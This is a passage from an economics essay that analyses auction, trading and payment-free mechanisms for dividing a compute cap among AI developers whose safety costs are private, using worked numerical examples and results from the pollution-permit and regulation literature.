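A more familiar method is a uniform-price auction. Each developer states how many permits it would buy at each price, and the regulator sells all 10 at the price where total demand equals supply. If both developers bid honestly, that price is 2. The low-cost developer pays 12 and makes a profit of 18, and the high-cost developer pays 8 and makes a profit of 8.

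The regulator could also give each developer 5 free permits and let them trade. At a price of 2, the low-cost developer buys one from its rival, which leaves them with profits of 28 and 18.

| Rule | Low-cost developer: payment | Low-cost developer: profit | High-cost developer: payment | High-cost developer: profit | Government revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 2 | 28 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
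| Uniform-price auction, honest bids | 12 | 18 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| Equal free permits with trading | 2, to its rival | 28 | −2 | 18 | 0 |

The high-cost developer gets 4 permits in every row, the same number a fully informed regulator would have given it. So the developer does not have to lose any compute because the regulator doesn't know its safety costs. Its profit, however, ranges from 8 to 18, depending on who gets the money, and 18 is what it would earn with no cap. A government that wants the revenue will prefer the uniform-price auction, and may depart from the efficient allocation to raise more.

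Hahn and Stavins, in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call one part of this the independence property. Under certain conditions, the final allocation after trading does not depend on who received the permits first, so a government can distribute them in whatever way it thinks fair without reducing efficiency. If the government gave all 10 permits to the high-cost developer, the low-cost one would buy 6 at a price of 2 each, and only the developers' profits would change.

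The rules also differ in how much they reward a developer for lowering its safety cost. If the high-cost developer found a way to reduce its cost from 4 to 2, total net value would rise by 9. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves its own profit would also rise by 9, from 14 to 23, so it would invest in the reduction exactly when doing so was worthwhile overall. In the uniform-price auction it would gain only 4.5, because its stronger demand would push the permit price up to 3. With equal free permits it would gain 9.5, slightly more than the rise in total net value.

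### Mechanisms from pollution control

Economists developed most of these auction mechanisms for pollution permits. Pollution permits are substitute permits, but the mechanisms also work for conditional permits because they use only each firm's demand. They were also meant to find the right total number of permits.

Suppose that when total training compute is *L* units, one more unit does harm of *L*/5. At a total of 10, one more unit does harm of 2 and is also worth 2 to either developer. The best cap is therefore 10, but a regulator could work that out only if it knew the developers' demand.

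Licences alone and charges alone each give firms a reason to lie, so Kwerel (1977), in *To Tell the Truth*, proposed combining licences with a subsidy. Montero (2006), in *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons*, sets out how the scheme works:

1. The regulator explains the rules and asks each firm for its demand for licences.
2. It adds up the answers and finds the quantity at which reported demand equals marginal harm.
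3. It issues that many tradable licences, and offers to buy back any unused ones at a price equal to the marginal harm.
4. The firms trade.

In the example, honest reports lead to 10 permits and a price of 2. If both developers report a safety cost of zero, the regulator issues about 14.3 permits and offers about 2.86 for each unused one, so nobody sells for less. If both report a safety cost of 4, the regulator issues about 8.6 permits, and scarcity raises the price to about 2.71. Underreporting and overreporting both raise the price, so developers that have to buy their permits pay more. A developer that expects the others to be honest therefore has no reason to lie.

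The scheme relies on firms being too small to influence the price and on how they get their permits. Montero shows that if the regulator gives permits away, firms report as much demand as they can. In the example, each developer would get about 7.1 free permits after both reported zero, and would sell some back to the government at the higher price. The low-cost developer's profit would be about 33.6, compared with 28 if both were honest and received 5 permits each. The scheme seems a poor choice for compute, because there are few developers and they would probably lobby for free permits.

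Dasgupta and colleagues dropped the assumption of a competitive market and adapted the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule to pollution. Firms report their costs, and the regulator calculates the best level of pollution for each. It then gives each firm a schedule showing the tax at every level of pollution the firm could choose. The tax is the harm from total pollution at that level, plus the other firms' clean-up costs, plus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. The tax and the firm's own clean-up cost therefore add up to the cost to society plus an amount the firm can't change, so the firm does best by reporting truthfully and polluting at the best level. Unlike Kwerel's scheme, this also works when different firms' pollution does different amounts of harm, and the harm probably differs between AI models too.

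The auction works less well if the total is fixed in advance, as under a compute cap. Montero describes an outcome in which every firm claims it would have no clean-up costs if allowed to emit an equal share of the total, then emits that share and pays nothing. With two developers, this would mean 5 units each. No firm would want to change its report, and the regulator would learn nothing about the firms' actual costs.

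Montero's own auction, which the American Economic Review published in 2008, gets around this while looking much like an ordinary sale. Each firm submits a sealed demand schedule. For each firm in turn, the regulator subtracts the other firms' demand from the total supply, which shows how many permits would be left for that firm at each price. The firm buys the quantity at which this residual supply meets its own demand, and everyone ends up facing the same price. The regulator then refunds part of the money. If *D*ᵢ(*q*) is the area under firm *i*'s residual supply curve up to *q* permits, and *p* is the price, the refund is this fraction of what the firm paid:

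αᵢ = 1 − *D*ᵢ(*q*) / (*pq*)

The area *D*ᵢ(*q*) is the loss that the firm's permits cause everyone else, so the firm's net payment is the same as under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. With a fixed cap of 10, the high-cost developer buys 4 permits for 8 and gets 6 back, while the low-cost developer buys 6 for 12 and gets 10 back, so each pays a net 2. If the total could vary and harm rose as above, they would also pay for the harm their training added, bringing the net payments to about 6.7 for the high-cost developer and 9 for the low-cost one.

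The firms don't need to know anything about each other. The regulator needs to know only how many permits it will supply at each price, though it must be able to monitor use perfectly. With more firms, each has less influence on the price and the refunds shrink. In Montero's example with identical firms and a flexible supply, refunds are 10% of payments with three firms and 2.6% with ten. Large refunds are therefore a sign of little competition.

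Firms may object that the government keeps the rest of the money. The government cannot return all of it without affecting their bids, but it can get close by basing each firm's extra refund on what the others would have paid without that firm. For three identical firms, these refunds could total between 60% and 150% of what the government collected, so it would have to reduce them to avoid a loss. For ten firms, the range is 90% to 111%.

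Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, simulates the auction for five polluters on the Bio-Bio River in Chile. A compute regulator would face a number of firms closer to this than to the hundreds in a carbon market. He calculates that giving every polluter the same discharge limit would cost them $11.7 million a year. The auction would reduce this to $6.2 million, of which $2.5 million is payments for permits. Four of the five would be better off than under the uniform limit. The fifth, a paper mill called Inforsa, would be worse off even after a refund of $577,913, so an efficient auction can still leave a company with a legitimate complaint.

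*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an auction specifically for AI, but it does not divide up a fixed quantity, as a permit auction would. A developer's bid is the money it spends on making its model comply. The regulator approves the release of every model above a minimum standard, then pairs these models at random and gives the more compliant one in each pair a bonus, such as a tax credit. The paper assumes that developers differ in how much they value approval and the bonus, but that any given level of compliance costs them all the same.

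### When there are only a few bidders

The uniform-price auction gave the efficient allocation assuming both developers bid honestly, but with two bidders they probably would not. Suppose the high-cost developer is honest but the low-cost one asks for only 4 permits, whatever the price. The high-cost developer then gets the other 6. It wants no more than 6 even for free, so the price falls to zero. The low-cost developer gets 2 fewer permits but pays nothing for its 4, so its profit rises from 18 to 24. Its rival's profit rises from 8 to 18. Neither would now gain by changing its bid.

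The auction gives 4 permits to the low-cost developer and 6 to the high-cost one, the reverse of the efficient allocation. Total net value is 42, less than the 45 from an equal split without an auction. *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel and Cramton, 1998) describes the general pattern, in which large bidders understate their demand to keep down the price of everything they buy, and sometimes lose units to smaller bidders that value them less. The published version, by Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014), shows that such bidding generally makes the allocation inefficient, and that making each bidder pay what it bid does not solve the problem.

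The size of the error is also hard to predict. Other pairs of bids in the example also lead to a price of zero, and some split the permits 5 and 5 or 6 and 4. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) note that researchers usually cannot calculate the equilibrium bids in such auctions. A minimum price of 2 would fix the example, but the regulator could choose it only if it already knew the costs. *Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying number of bidders and units* (2014) found that more competition helps, but a regulator cannot easily create more frontier developers.

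Montero points out that a large firm might skip the auction, let smaller firms buy the permits cheaply, and then buy from them, taking care not to push up the resale price. His refunds remove the reason to do this, because a firm already pays no more than the loss it causes.

The refunds do not prevent collusion. The developers could agree that only one of them will bid. That developer displaces no rival, so it gets all 10 permits for nothing and passes some on to the other. Together they save the 4 that they would have paid under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, or the 20 that they would have paid by bidding honestly in a uniform-price auction. They still want to divide the permits 6 and 4, because that split gives them the largest total gain to share. Montero shows that the most profitable collusion in his auction leaves the allocation efficient, provided the firms can pay each other and enforce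 the deal. They could easily hide those payments in permit transfers after the auction. A regulator that cares only about where the compute goes therefore has little reason to worry about such collusion, but a treasury might object to the lost revenue.

### Market power after free allocation

Giving permits away avoids low bids at auction, but a large firm can still distort the price when permits are resold. Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, studied a market in which one firm is large enough to influence the permit price. As Montero explains the model, the large firm announces how many permits it will buy or sell, and the smaller firms then trade at whatever price clears the market. A large buyer buys too few permits, to keep the price down, and a large seller sells too few, to keep it up.

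Suppose each developer starts with 5 free permits, and the low-cost developer uses its influence over the price while the high-cost developer takes the price as given. The low-cost developer buys two-thirds of a permit at a price of about 1.67, instead of one permit at a price of 2. The high-cost developer keeps about 4.3 permits, and little value is lost. But if the low-cost developer started with all 10 permits and had the same influence, it would sell only about 2.7, leaving the high-cost developer well short of the efficient 4. If the high-cost developer started with all 10 and had the influence, it would sell only 4 and keep 6 instead of the efficient 4.

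The independence property therefore fails when a developer can move the price, because whoever starts with the permits tends to keep too many. Hahn found that the problem disappears only if the large firm starts with exactly its efficient allocation, and a regulator that could arrange this would not need a market.

How much this matters in practice is uncertain. In the American sulphur market, four firms received 43% of the permits for 1995–99. Two studies that Montero reviews found no sign that these firms manipulated the price, though neither compared prices directly with clean-up costs. In southern California's market for nitrogen oxides, electricity generators seem to have used high permit prices to justify charging more for power. The Fox River market in Wisconsin, which had few polluters, had a different problem, with only one documented trade despite large expected savings.

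### Bargaining over permits

Two developers would more likely bargain than trade at a market price. Each would have a reason to hide how much it wanted the permits, which can prevent a deal that would benefit both.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that this problem can be unavoidable. In their model, a seller owns a single object, and neither the seller nor the buyer knows what it is worth to the other. If those values can fall anywhere within two overlapping ranges, no bargaining procedure always produces the efficient outcome unless it forces someone to take part or an outsider adds money. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* explains that each side needs a large enough profit to make honesty worthwhile, and the gains from trade are too small to cover both. When both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best voluntary procedure produces a sale only if the buyer values the object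 at least 0.25 more than the seller does. An outsider would have to add 1/6 on average to make every worthwhile sale happen.

This theorem does not settle whether compute permits can be traded efficiently. Its conclusion can fail when there are only a few possible values. In the running example, if everyone knows that each developer's cost is either 2 or 4, a simple rule works. Each developer gets 5 free permits and reports its cost. If the reports differ, the one with the lower cost buys one permit from the other for 2. Both do best by reporting honestly, the result is always efficient, and the government neither pays nor collects anything. Permits are also divisible, and the textbook section *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* cites a 1991 result by Preston McAfee that efficient trade can be possible when quantities are continuous.

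Real safety costs could take many values, though, and one fixed price is unlikely to suit them all. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) shows that fixing the price in advance makes truthful, efficient trade possible for a single unit, if efficiency means only making the trades that both sides would accept at that price. With several units, it is again impossible.

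Permits are easier to allocate efficiently when developers start with equal shares. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) considers partners who jointly own an asset and want it to go to whoever values it most. If one partner owns everything, no voluntary procedure always achieves this without outside money, but if the partners own equal shares, such a procedure always exists. In one version, each partner submits a bid and pays that bid minus the average of the others' bids. The highest bidder gets the asset, and the payments add up to zero. For two partners whose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an efficient procedure exists as long as neither starts with more than about 79% of the asset.

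A partner with equal shares does not know whether it will end up buying or selling, so it has less reason to overstate or understate its value. The same should be true of a developer that starts with half the permits and doesn't know whether its rival's safety costs are higher or lower than its own. The theorem doesn't apply exactly, because it assumes that every share is worth the same to a given partner and that one partner ends up with the whole asset, while each additional unit of compute is worth less to a developer than the last. Still, the theorem gives a good reason not to allocate the whole cap to one developer and rely on resale to correct the allocation.

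## Why a regulator that wants revenue gives high-cost developers fewer permits

An efficient auction gives the high-cost developer the same 4 permits that a fully informed regulator would, but it can leave both developers with large profits. Suppose the regulator cares only about revenue. If it knew both developers' safety costs, it would still give 6 permits to the low-cost developer and 4 to the high-cost developer, because that division creates the most value to collect. It would then charge the low-cost developer 30 and the high-cost developer 16, the full value of the permits to each.

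A regulator that has to ask developers for their costs cannot charge this much. A low-cost developer that told the truth would keep nothing. If it claimed a cost of 4 and its rival's cost really was 4, each would get 5 permits and pay 17.5. The permits would be worth 27.5 to the low-cost developer, so it would keep 10 by lying. Charging developers according to what they can afford therefore gives them a reason to overstate their costs, whereas they gained by understating them when permits were free.

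*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) derives the best response to this kind of lie. The regulator sets a monopolist's price and subsidy based on the costs the firm reports. It wants to maximise a weighted sum of the firm's profit and the consumers' surplus, which is what consumers gain from buying the product. It must set the price and subsidy so that the firm doesn't make a loss and can't gain by misreporting. A compute regulator has several developers and a fixed cap instead of one firm and its customers, so the result needs adapting, but the reasoning is the same.

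### The price of an honest answer

Suppose each developer's cost is equally likely to be 2 or 4, whatever the other's cost is. The regulator knows these odds and how much the developers value compute. As before, *Q*(4) is the number of permits a developer expects if it reports a cost of 4. Let *U*(2) and *U*(4) be the profits that developers with costs of 2 and 4 expect, after paying for their permits, if they report their costs honestly.

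A low-cost developer that claims a cost of 4 gets the same permits and the same bill as a real high-cost developer, but it spends 2 less on safety for each permit. It therefore expects a profit of *U*(4) + 2*Q*(4). To keep it honest, the regulator has to offer at least as much for the truth:

*U*(2) ≥ *U*(4) + 2*Q*(4)

Developers can also refuse to take part, so *U*(4) cannot be negative. The cheapest way to satisfy both conditions is to leave the high-cost developer with no profit and the low-cost developer with a profit of 2*Q*(4). The low-cost developer's profit is called an information rent because the developer gets it only for knowing something the regulator doesn't.

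A low-cost developer's rent depends on how many permits the regulator gives high-cost developers. Under the efficient allocation, a high-cost developer gets 4 permits against a low-cost rival and 5 against another high-cost one, or 4.5 on average. A low-cost developer therefore expects a rent of 9. If the regulator offered fewer permits to anyone reporting a cost of 4, low-cost developers would gain less by falsely reporting that cost, and their rent would fall.

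When the developers have 6 and 4 permits, the last permit is worth the same to each of them, so moving a small fraction of a permit from the high-cost developer to the low-cost one barely changes total net value. But it reduces the rent immediately. The regulator should keep moving permits until the value lost from moving a little more equals the rent saved.

We find that point by adding the rent to the high-cost developer's safety cost, which gives its virtual cost. Suppose the regulator promises one more permit to any developer that reports a cost of 4. Half the time, the developer has that cost and uses the permit. The other half, its cost is 2, and it collects 2 more in rent for reporting it truthfully. Each permit that a high-cost developer uses therefore costs the regulator 2 in rent, so the developer's virtual cost is 4 + 2 = 6. The low-cost developer's virtual cost is just 2, because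 a high-cost developer would lose money by imitating it.

The regulator then divides the permits as if the safety costs were 2 and 6. Setting 8 − *q* for the low-cost developer equal to 4 − *q* for the high-cost one gives the low-cost developer 7 permits and the high-cost one 3. *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) derives the same formula for a monopolist with two possible costs, but there the regulator sets the high-cost firm's price at its virtual cost, so customers buy less from it.

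The following payments make honesty the best policy whatever the rival reports:

| Safety costs | Efficient permits | Permits when the regulator wants revenue | Payments | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 21.5 and 21.5 | 6 and 6 |
| 2 and 4 | 6 and 4 | 7 and 3 | 23.5 and 13.5 | 8 and 0 |
| 4 and 4 | 5 and 5 | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 | 0 and 0 |

The low-cost developer makes 6 or 8 depending on its rival, so its expected rent is 7. The high-cost developer makes nothing, but it would also make nothing if this regulator knew its cost. Because the regulator doesn't know the developers' costs, the high-cost developer loses a permit but no profit, while the low-cost developer gains a permit and a profit.

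If both developers have high costs, the regulator leaves 2 permits unissued, even though each developer would pay 1.5 for a fifth permit. It has to keep withholding them after it learns the developers' costs. If developers expected it to sell them later, a low-cost developer could claim a cost of 4 and buy the extra permits then.

The regulator must also ban resale. If the low-cost developer holds 7 permits and its rival holds 3, the low-cost developer's last permit is worth 1 to it, while another permit would be worth up to 3 to the rival, so the low-cost developer would sell one to the rival at a price of 2. Bulow and Roberts (1989), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, note that excluding resale allows a seller to discriminate among bidders. A government that followed Christoph's proposal and let developers trade could still withhold permits, but it would struggle to keep the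 division lopsided.

Distorting the allocation raises little extra revenue in the example. Averaged over the possible costs, the most the regulator could collect is 36.5 with the efficient allocation and 37.25 with the distorted one. The extra 0.75 costs the developers 2 in profit. A government might reasonably decide that 2% more revenue isn't worth the developers' loss.

### When costs can take many values

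Real safety costs will take more than two values, so suppose a developer's cost can lie anywhere between a lowest value and a highest value, *c*ₘₐₓ. Let *F*(*c*) be the probability that the cost is at most *c*, and let *f*(*c*) be the probability density at *c*, which measures how common costs near *c* are.

The regulator now has to stop each developer from imitating one with a slightly higher cost. If two developers' costs differ by a small amount *d*, the cheaper one must earn about *d* × *Q*(*c*) more. Adding up these steps from *c* to the highest possible cost gives a developer's profit:

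*U*(*c*) = *U*(*c*ₘₐₓ) + ∫ *Q*(*s*) d*s*, with *s* running from *c* to *c*ₘₐₓ

The regulator sets *U*(*c*ₘₐₓ) to zero, and the integral is the information rent. The integral adds up the permits promised at every cost above the developer's own, so promising more permits to a high-cost developer raises the profit of every developer with lower costs.

Promising one more permit at a cost of *s* raises the rent of all developers with lower costs, who turn up with probability *F*(*s*). Only developers with costs close to *s* use the permit, and their density is *f*(*s*). The rent per permit used is therefore *F*(*s*)/*f*(*s*). If the government values a dollar of developers' profit at *w* dollars of revenue, each dollar of rent costs it 1 − *w*, so a developer's virtual cost is:

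*c* + (1 − *w*) × *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*)

Suppose each developer's cost is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 4. Then *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*) is *c* − 2, and a regulator that cares only about revenue uses a virtual cost of 2*c* − 2. Developers with costs of 2 and 4 again get 7 permits and 3. Developers with costs of 2.5 and 3.5 get 6 and 4, instead of the efficient 5.5 and 4.5. In this example, whenever the cap binds, the gap between the developers' permits is twice what it would be under the efficient allocation.

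In *Optimal Auction Design*, Myerson (1981) had already derived the equivalent formula for a seller with one object and several bidders. Suppose the seller has no use for the object and faces only one bidder, whose value for it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The seller does best by refusing any offer below 50. The object then goes unsold half the time, but the seller's expected revenue is 25. If the seller would accept any price, the bidder would offer next to nothing. The regulator leaves permits unissued for the same reason.

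Bulow and Roberts explain this using the economics of monopoly. A monopolist sells less than it could because attracting one more customer means lowering the price for the others. It therefore looks at marginal revenue, the extra money it makes after subtracting that loss, and Myerson's formula calculates this same quantity. A regulator selling permits is also a monopolist, and a high-cost developer resembles the customer who will buy only if the price comes down.

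The auction that raises the most revenue does not always sell to the highest bidder. In Bulow and Roberts's example, bidder A values an object at between 0 and 10 and bidder B at between 10 and 30, with every value in each range equally likely. If A's value is 8 and B's is 17, the seller should sell to A for 7. This is because B might have been willing to pay as much as 30, and would have little reason to reveal this if a bid of 17 were sure to win.

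A compute regulator would do something similar if it expected different costs from different developers. Suppose it expects one developer's cost to be between 2 and 4, and expects a cost between 3 and 5 for another that publishes its models' weights. If their actual costs are 3.5 and 4, both have a virtual cost of 5 and get 5 permits each. The efficient allocation would give the developer with open weights only 4.75. The regulator treats that developer more leniently because it expected its costs to be higher. The disadvantage is therefore greatest for a developer whose costs are higher than the regulator had reason to expect.

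These formulas require the regulator to know how likely each cost is, which is difficult in a new industry. Myerson shows that if a seller gets the probabilities wrong, bidders still have no reason to lie, but the seller will raise less than it could have. Guo and Shmaya study the harder problem of regulating a firm when the regulator knows much less about the industry than the firm does.

### When the high-cost developer gets nothing

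In the two-cost example, let φ be the probability that a developer has a low cost. If the regulator cares only about revenue, the high-cost developer's virtual cost is 4 + 2φ/(1 − φ). This rises with φ because the regulator pays the rent more often and has fewer high-cost developers to sell to.

| Probability of a low cost | High-cost developer's virtual cost | Low-cost developer's permits | High-cost developer's permits |
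|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4.67 | 6.33 | 3.67 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 3/4 or more | 10 or more | 8 | 0 |

The table shows the outcome when one low-cost and one high-cost developer take part. Once the probability that a developer has low costs reaches 3/4, the regulator excludes the high-cost developer. The first unit of compute is worth 10 to that developer, which is more than its safety cost of 4 but no more than its virtual cost. The low-cost developer uses 8 permits and the other 2 go unused. If both developers have high costs, which happens one time in 16 when the probability is exactly 3/4, neither trains.

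Exclusion raises much more revenue than the small distortion did. At a probability of 3/4, expected revenue increases from about 37.6 under the efficient allocation to about 42.9 under exclusion. Exclusion also reduces net value by about 7.4, so the developers lose far more than the government gains.

A high-cost developer therefore does worst when most of its rivals have low safety costs. If automated testing made safety work cheap for nearly everyone, a regulator that wanted revenue might shut out the last developer that lacked it. I think that would be a bad use of the regulator's power, especially if the developer could license the same tools.

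### The argument for a systematic disadvantage

We can now set out what it takes for the best scheme to give high-cost developers fewer permits than a fully informed regulator would:

1. Permits are conditional.
2. Each developer's safety cost is fixed, and only the developer knows it.
3. The regulator values a dollar of revenue more than a dollar of developers' profit.
4. The regulator can charge developers for permits or pay them.
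5. The developers' costs are independent, and the regulator has the same expectations about each.
6. One developer's training affects its rivals only by using up the cap.
7. Every developer would earn the same if it refused to take part.

The example also assumes that the developers value compute equally and cannot resell permits. If costs can take many values, *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*) should rise with *c*, as it does when all costs in a range are equally likely. Otherwise a developer may lose less than one with a slightly lower cost. If the virtual cost falls over some range, the regulator would like to give more permits to developers with higher costs in that range, but it cannot do so and still get honest cost reports. The best it can do is treat all costs in that range alike.

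Under these assumptions, the regulator calculates virtual costs by adding nothing to the lowest possible cost and progressively more to higher ones. This shifts permits from high-cost developers to low-cost developers or leaves them unissued.

Several of the premises are easy to doubt. Substitute permits, for example, go mainly to high-cost developers. A regulator might learn something about costs from audits or from what rivals report, and Myerson gives an example in which related values let the seller collect the object's full value without misallocating it. Developers racing one another also care about how much their rivals train. A regulator that can neither pay developers nor charge them faces a different problem. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) studies that problem for a monopoly and finds that excluding higher-cost firms can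 still be optimal. *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy* (Wei and Zou, 2025) rules out only payments to the firm.

The third premise, about revenue, and the seventh, about what developers could earn elsewhere, depend more on the government's aims and the developers' alternatives than on what the regulator can learn.

### How much more revenue is worth than profit

The analysis so far gives no weight to developers' profit, which is an extreme assumption because the profit benefits their owners. Armstrong and Sappington give two standard reasons for valuing profit less than consumers' gains. Shareholders may be richer than consumers, and many of them may live elsewhere. A government might therefore want to collect nearly all the profit if its frontier developers are mostly foreign-owned, but it would be much less keen to do so if it sees them as national assets.

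Another reason to want permit revenue is that it can replace taxes, which discourage useful activity. If raising a dollar in tax costs the public $1.30, a dollar of permit revenue that replaces it is worth $1.30. Armstrong and Sappington cite an estimate by the economist Jean-Jacques Laffont that the extra cost of raising a dollar in tax is about 30 cents in developed countries and well over a dollar in less developed ones. At 30 cents, a government that otherwise cares equally about everyone would set *w* at 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

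| Government's view of profit | *w* | High-cost developer's virtual cost | Permits for costs of 2 and 4 | Permits for two high-cost developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth nothing | 0 | 6 | 7 and 3 | 4 each, with 2 unissued |
| Worth half as much as revenue | 0.5 | 5 | 6.5 and 3.5 | 5 each |
| Worth less only because taxes are costly | 0.77 | 4.46 | 6.23 and 3.77 | 5 each |
| Worth as much as revenue | 1 | 4 | 6 and 4 | 5 each |

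The high-cost developer loses a whole permit if the regulator cares only about revenue, but less than a quarter of one if the regulator wants revenue only to avoid costly taxes. In that second case, with *w* at 0.77, the regulator is also unlikely to exclude a high-cost developer, because it would do so only if the probability of a low cost were about 93% or more.

In the last row, the distortion disappears even though the regulator still doesn't know anyone's cost. The regulator must still leave the low-cost developer a rent of at least 9 on average, but it doesn't count this as a loss, because the money is worth as much to the developer as to the government. Armstrong and Sappington describe a rule for this case that pays a monopolist the full gain its customers get from its chosen price, so the monopolist chooses the price that is best for everyone combined. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule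 uses the same idea.

Private information therefore puts high-cost developers at a disadvantage in permits only if the government also wants to take the rent away from low-cost developers. I find this third premise plausible, since most governments would rather have a dollar than leave it with an AI company. But for a government in a developed country that gives developers' profit its normal weight, 30 cents on the dollar is probably a better guide than *w* = 0, and the resulting disadvantage is small.

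### Developers that can move abroad

The seventh premise is that all developers would earn the same amount if they refused to take part. This amount was zero in the example, but a frontier developer might be able to move to another country. The effect on the allocation depends on whether moving is more attractive to low-cost or high-cost developers.

Suppose the government again cares only about revenue and both costs are equally likely. If the other country requires no safety work, both developers would earn the same amount there, *K*, after paying to move. The regulator has to leave each of them *K* more than before. This does not change how much a low-cost developer gains by lying, so if both developers stay, the low-cost one still gets 7 permits and the high-cost one 3.

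The developers may not both stay, though. When their costs differ, a fully informed regulator would keep the high-cost developer as long as *K* was below 14, the amount that developer adds to total net value. A regulator that also had to pay information rents would let it leave once *K* was above 7. The developer would then train abroad without safeguards. If the government had imposed the cap because it feared unsafe models, it might regret gaining revenue this way.

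The result is different if the other country requires the same safety work but has no cap. The low-cost developer would make 32 there and the high-cost one 18, minus the cost of moving, so the low-cost developer now has the better alternative. If a low-cost developer can credibly threaten to leave, a high-cost developer may want to pass for one. *Countervailing incentives in agency problems* (Lewis and Sappington, 1989) analyzes situations like this, in which a reason to understate costs works against the usual reason to overstate them.

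Armstrong and Sappington, in *Toward a Synthesis of Models of Regulatory Policy Design with Limited Information*, show when the two temptations cancel in a two-cost model of a monopoly. Their analysis concerns fixed costs, but the arithmetic also works for profits abroad. In the compute example, the answer depends on the cost of moving:

| Cost of moving | Low-cost developer's profit abroad | High-cost developer's profit abroad | Low-cost developer's permits | High-cost developer's permits | Who earns an information rent |
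|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | None | 7 | 3 | Low-cost developer |
| 22 | 10 | None | 6 | 4 | Neither |
| 16 | 16 | 2 | 7 | 3 | High-cost developer |

If moving costs 30, the low-cost developer could make a profit of only 2 abroad. It already expects a profit of 7 at home, so its threat to leave has no effect.

If moving costs 22, the regulator has to leave the low-cost developer 10 to stop it from moving, which is more than the 9 needed to get it to report its cost truthfully under the efficient allocation. Taking permits from the high-cost developer would save no money, so the regulator gives it the full 4 permits. The high-cost developer might want to claim a cost of 2 to collect the 10, but it would then have to use the 5.5 permits that a low-cost developer gets on average, at an extra safety cost of 2 each. It reports its cost truthfully because the extra safety costs would total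 11, more than the 10 it would collect.

If moving costs 16, the regulator has to leave the low-cost developer a profit of 16, and the high-cost developer then gains by claiming to have low costs. To discourage this, the regulator makes low-cost developers take more permits, at a price a high-cost developer could not afford. With a monopolist, this would increase the firm's output if its costs were low and leave output at the efficient level if they were high. Under a joint cap, when the developers' costs differ, the extra permits come from the high-cost developer. That developer is back to 3 permits, although it now expects a profit of 4, twice what it could make abroad.

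The distortion disappears entirely only if moving abroad costs between 21 and 23, and it returns in full above 25 or below 20. A regulator is unlikely to be in that range, and even less likely to know that it is. The option to move therefore weakens the argument that high-cost developers are systematically disadvantaged, but it does not reliably protect them.

Differences in fixed safety costs can have the same effect without anyone moving. A developer may have a low cost per unit because it uses an expensive automated testing system. Suppose the system costs it 10 more than its rival spends on equipment. If the developer claimed a high cost per unit, it would also be claiming to have no such system to pay for, so the regulator would charge it more. The lie would save it 9 on average and cost it 10, so the regulator could use the efficient allocation and leave neither developer a rent. Armstrong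 and Sappington suggest that a regulator might even require technologies with this trade-off. It would have to act before developers pay for their testing systems, because a developer that has already paid no longer needs to recover the money to take part.

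## Allocation without payments: uniform caps, compute shares and lotteries

An auction requires the regulator to charge developers, and a new AI regulator might not have that power. Amador and Bagwell point out that regulators often have no authority to tax or subsidise firms. Such a regulator can only decide how much each developer may train, and its ignorance of their safety costs then affects the developers quite differently.

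### Why reports become useless

Suppose the regulator asks both developers for their safety costs and hands out 10 free permits, and the developers cannot pay each other for permits, since trading would take them back to the efficient allocation. An extra permit never hurts its holder, because a permit is a right to train, not a duty. Each developer will therefore report whichever cost gets it more permits, whatever its rival reports. The regulator can prevent this only by ignoring a developer's own report when deciding how many permits that developer gets. If it also treats the two developers alike, neither can get more than 5.

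In the example, each developer therefore gets 5 permits, and the total net value is 45 instead of 46. Because the regulator doesn't know the developers' safety costs, the high-cost developer gets one more permit than it otherwise would, and its rival gets one fewer. When the regulator wanted revenue, the same lack of information left the high-cost developer with one fewer permit.

Harrison and Lagunoff (2013), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design for a Global Commons*, get a similar result for countries that share a resource such as forests or fossil carbon. Each country benefits both from using the resource and from what all countries leave unused, and only the country itself knows how much it values use relative to conservation. The best quotas would give more to countries that value use highly if this information were public, but because every country would overstate its private value, the best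 quotas ignore it. Countries that looked identical at the start therefore always get identical quotas, even if they later come to value use differently.

Harrison and Lagunoff's reasoning applies better to separate limits for each developer than to the division of a fixed total. Lowering every country's quota leaves more of the resource for all of them to enjoy, whereas a regulator dividing a fixed total can give one developer more only by giving another less. Harrison and Lagunoff think payments could reduce the inefficiency if countries that place a high value on using the resource compensated the others. But they doubt that governments would agree, because poor countries might have to subsidise rich ones.

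Reports remain useful if a developer wants less than an equal share. Under the uniform rule, each developer gets what it asks for up to a common limit, which the regulator sets so that it hands out exactly the permits it has. If the high-cost developer's safety cost were 7 instead of 4, it would want only 3 units and would get them, leaving 7 for its rival. It would have no reason to lie, because a larger request would only bring permits it couldn't use. The efficient allocation would be 2.5 and 7.5, which is worth only 0.25 more in total.

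The uniform rule is the only rule that makes honesty the best policy, treats everyone alike, and never misses a chance to help one person without hurting another, as Massó and Neme (2001) explain in *Maximal Domain of Preferences in the Division Problem*. Sprumont (1991) proved this in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, assuming that each person has one ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction.

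### Whom a uniform cap restrains

A regulator could also set the same cap for every developer without collecting reports. Without a cap, the low-cost developer would choose 8 units and the other would choose 6, so a cap of 7 each restrains only the low-cost developer.

| Limit for each developer | Low-cost developer: units | High-cost developer: units | Efficient division of the same total | Net value lost |
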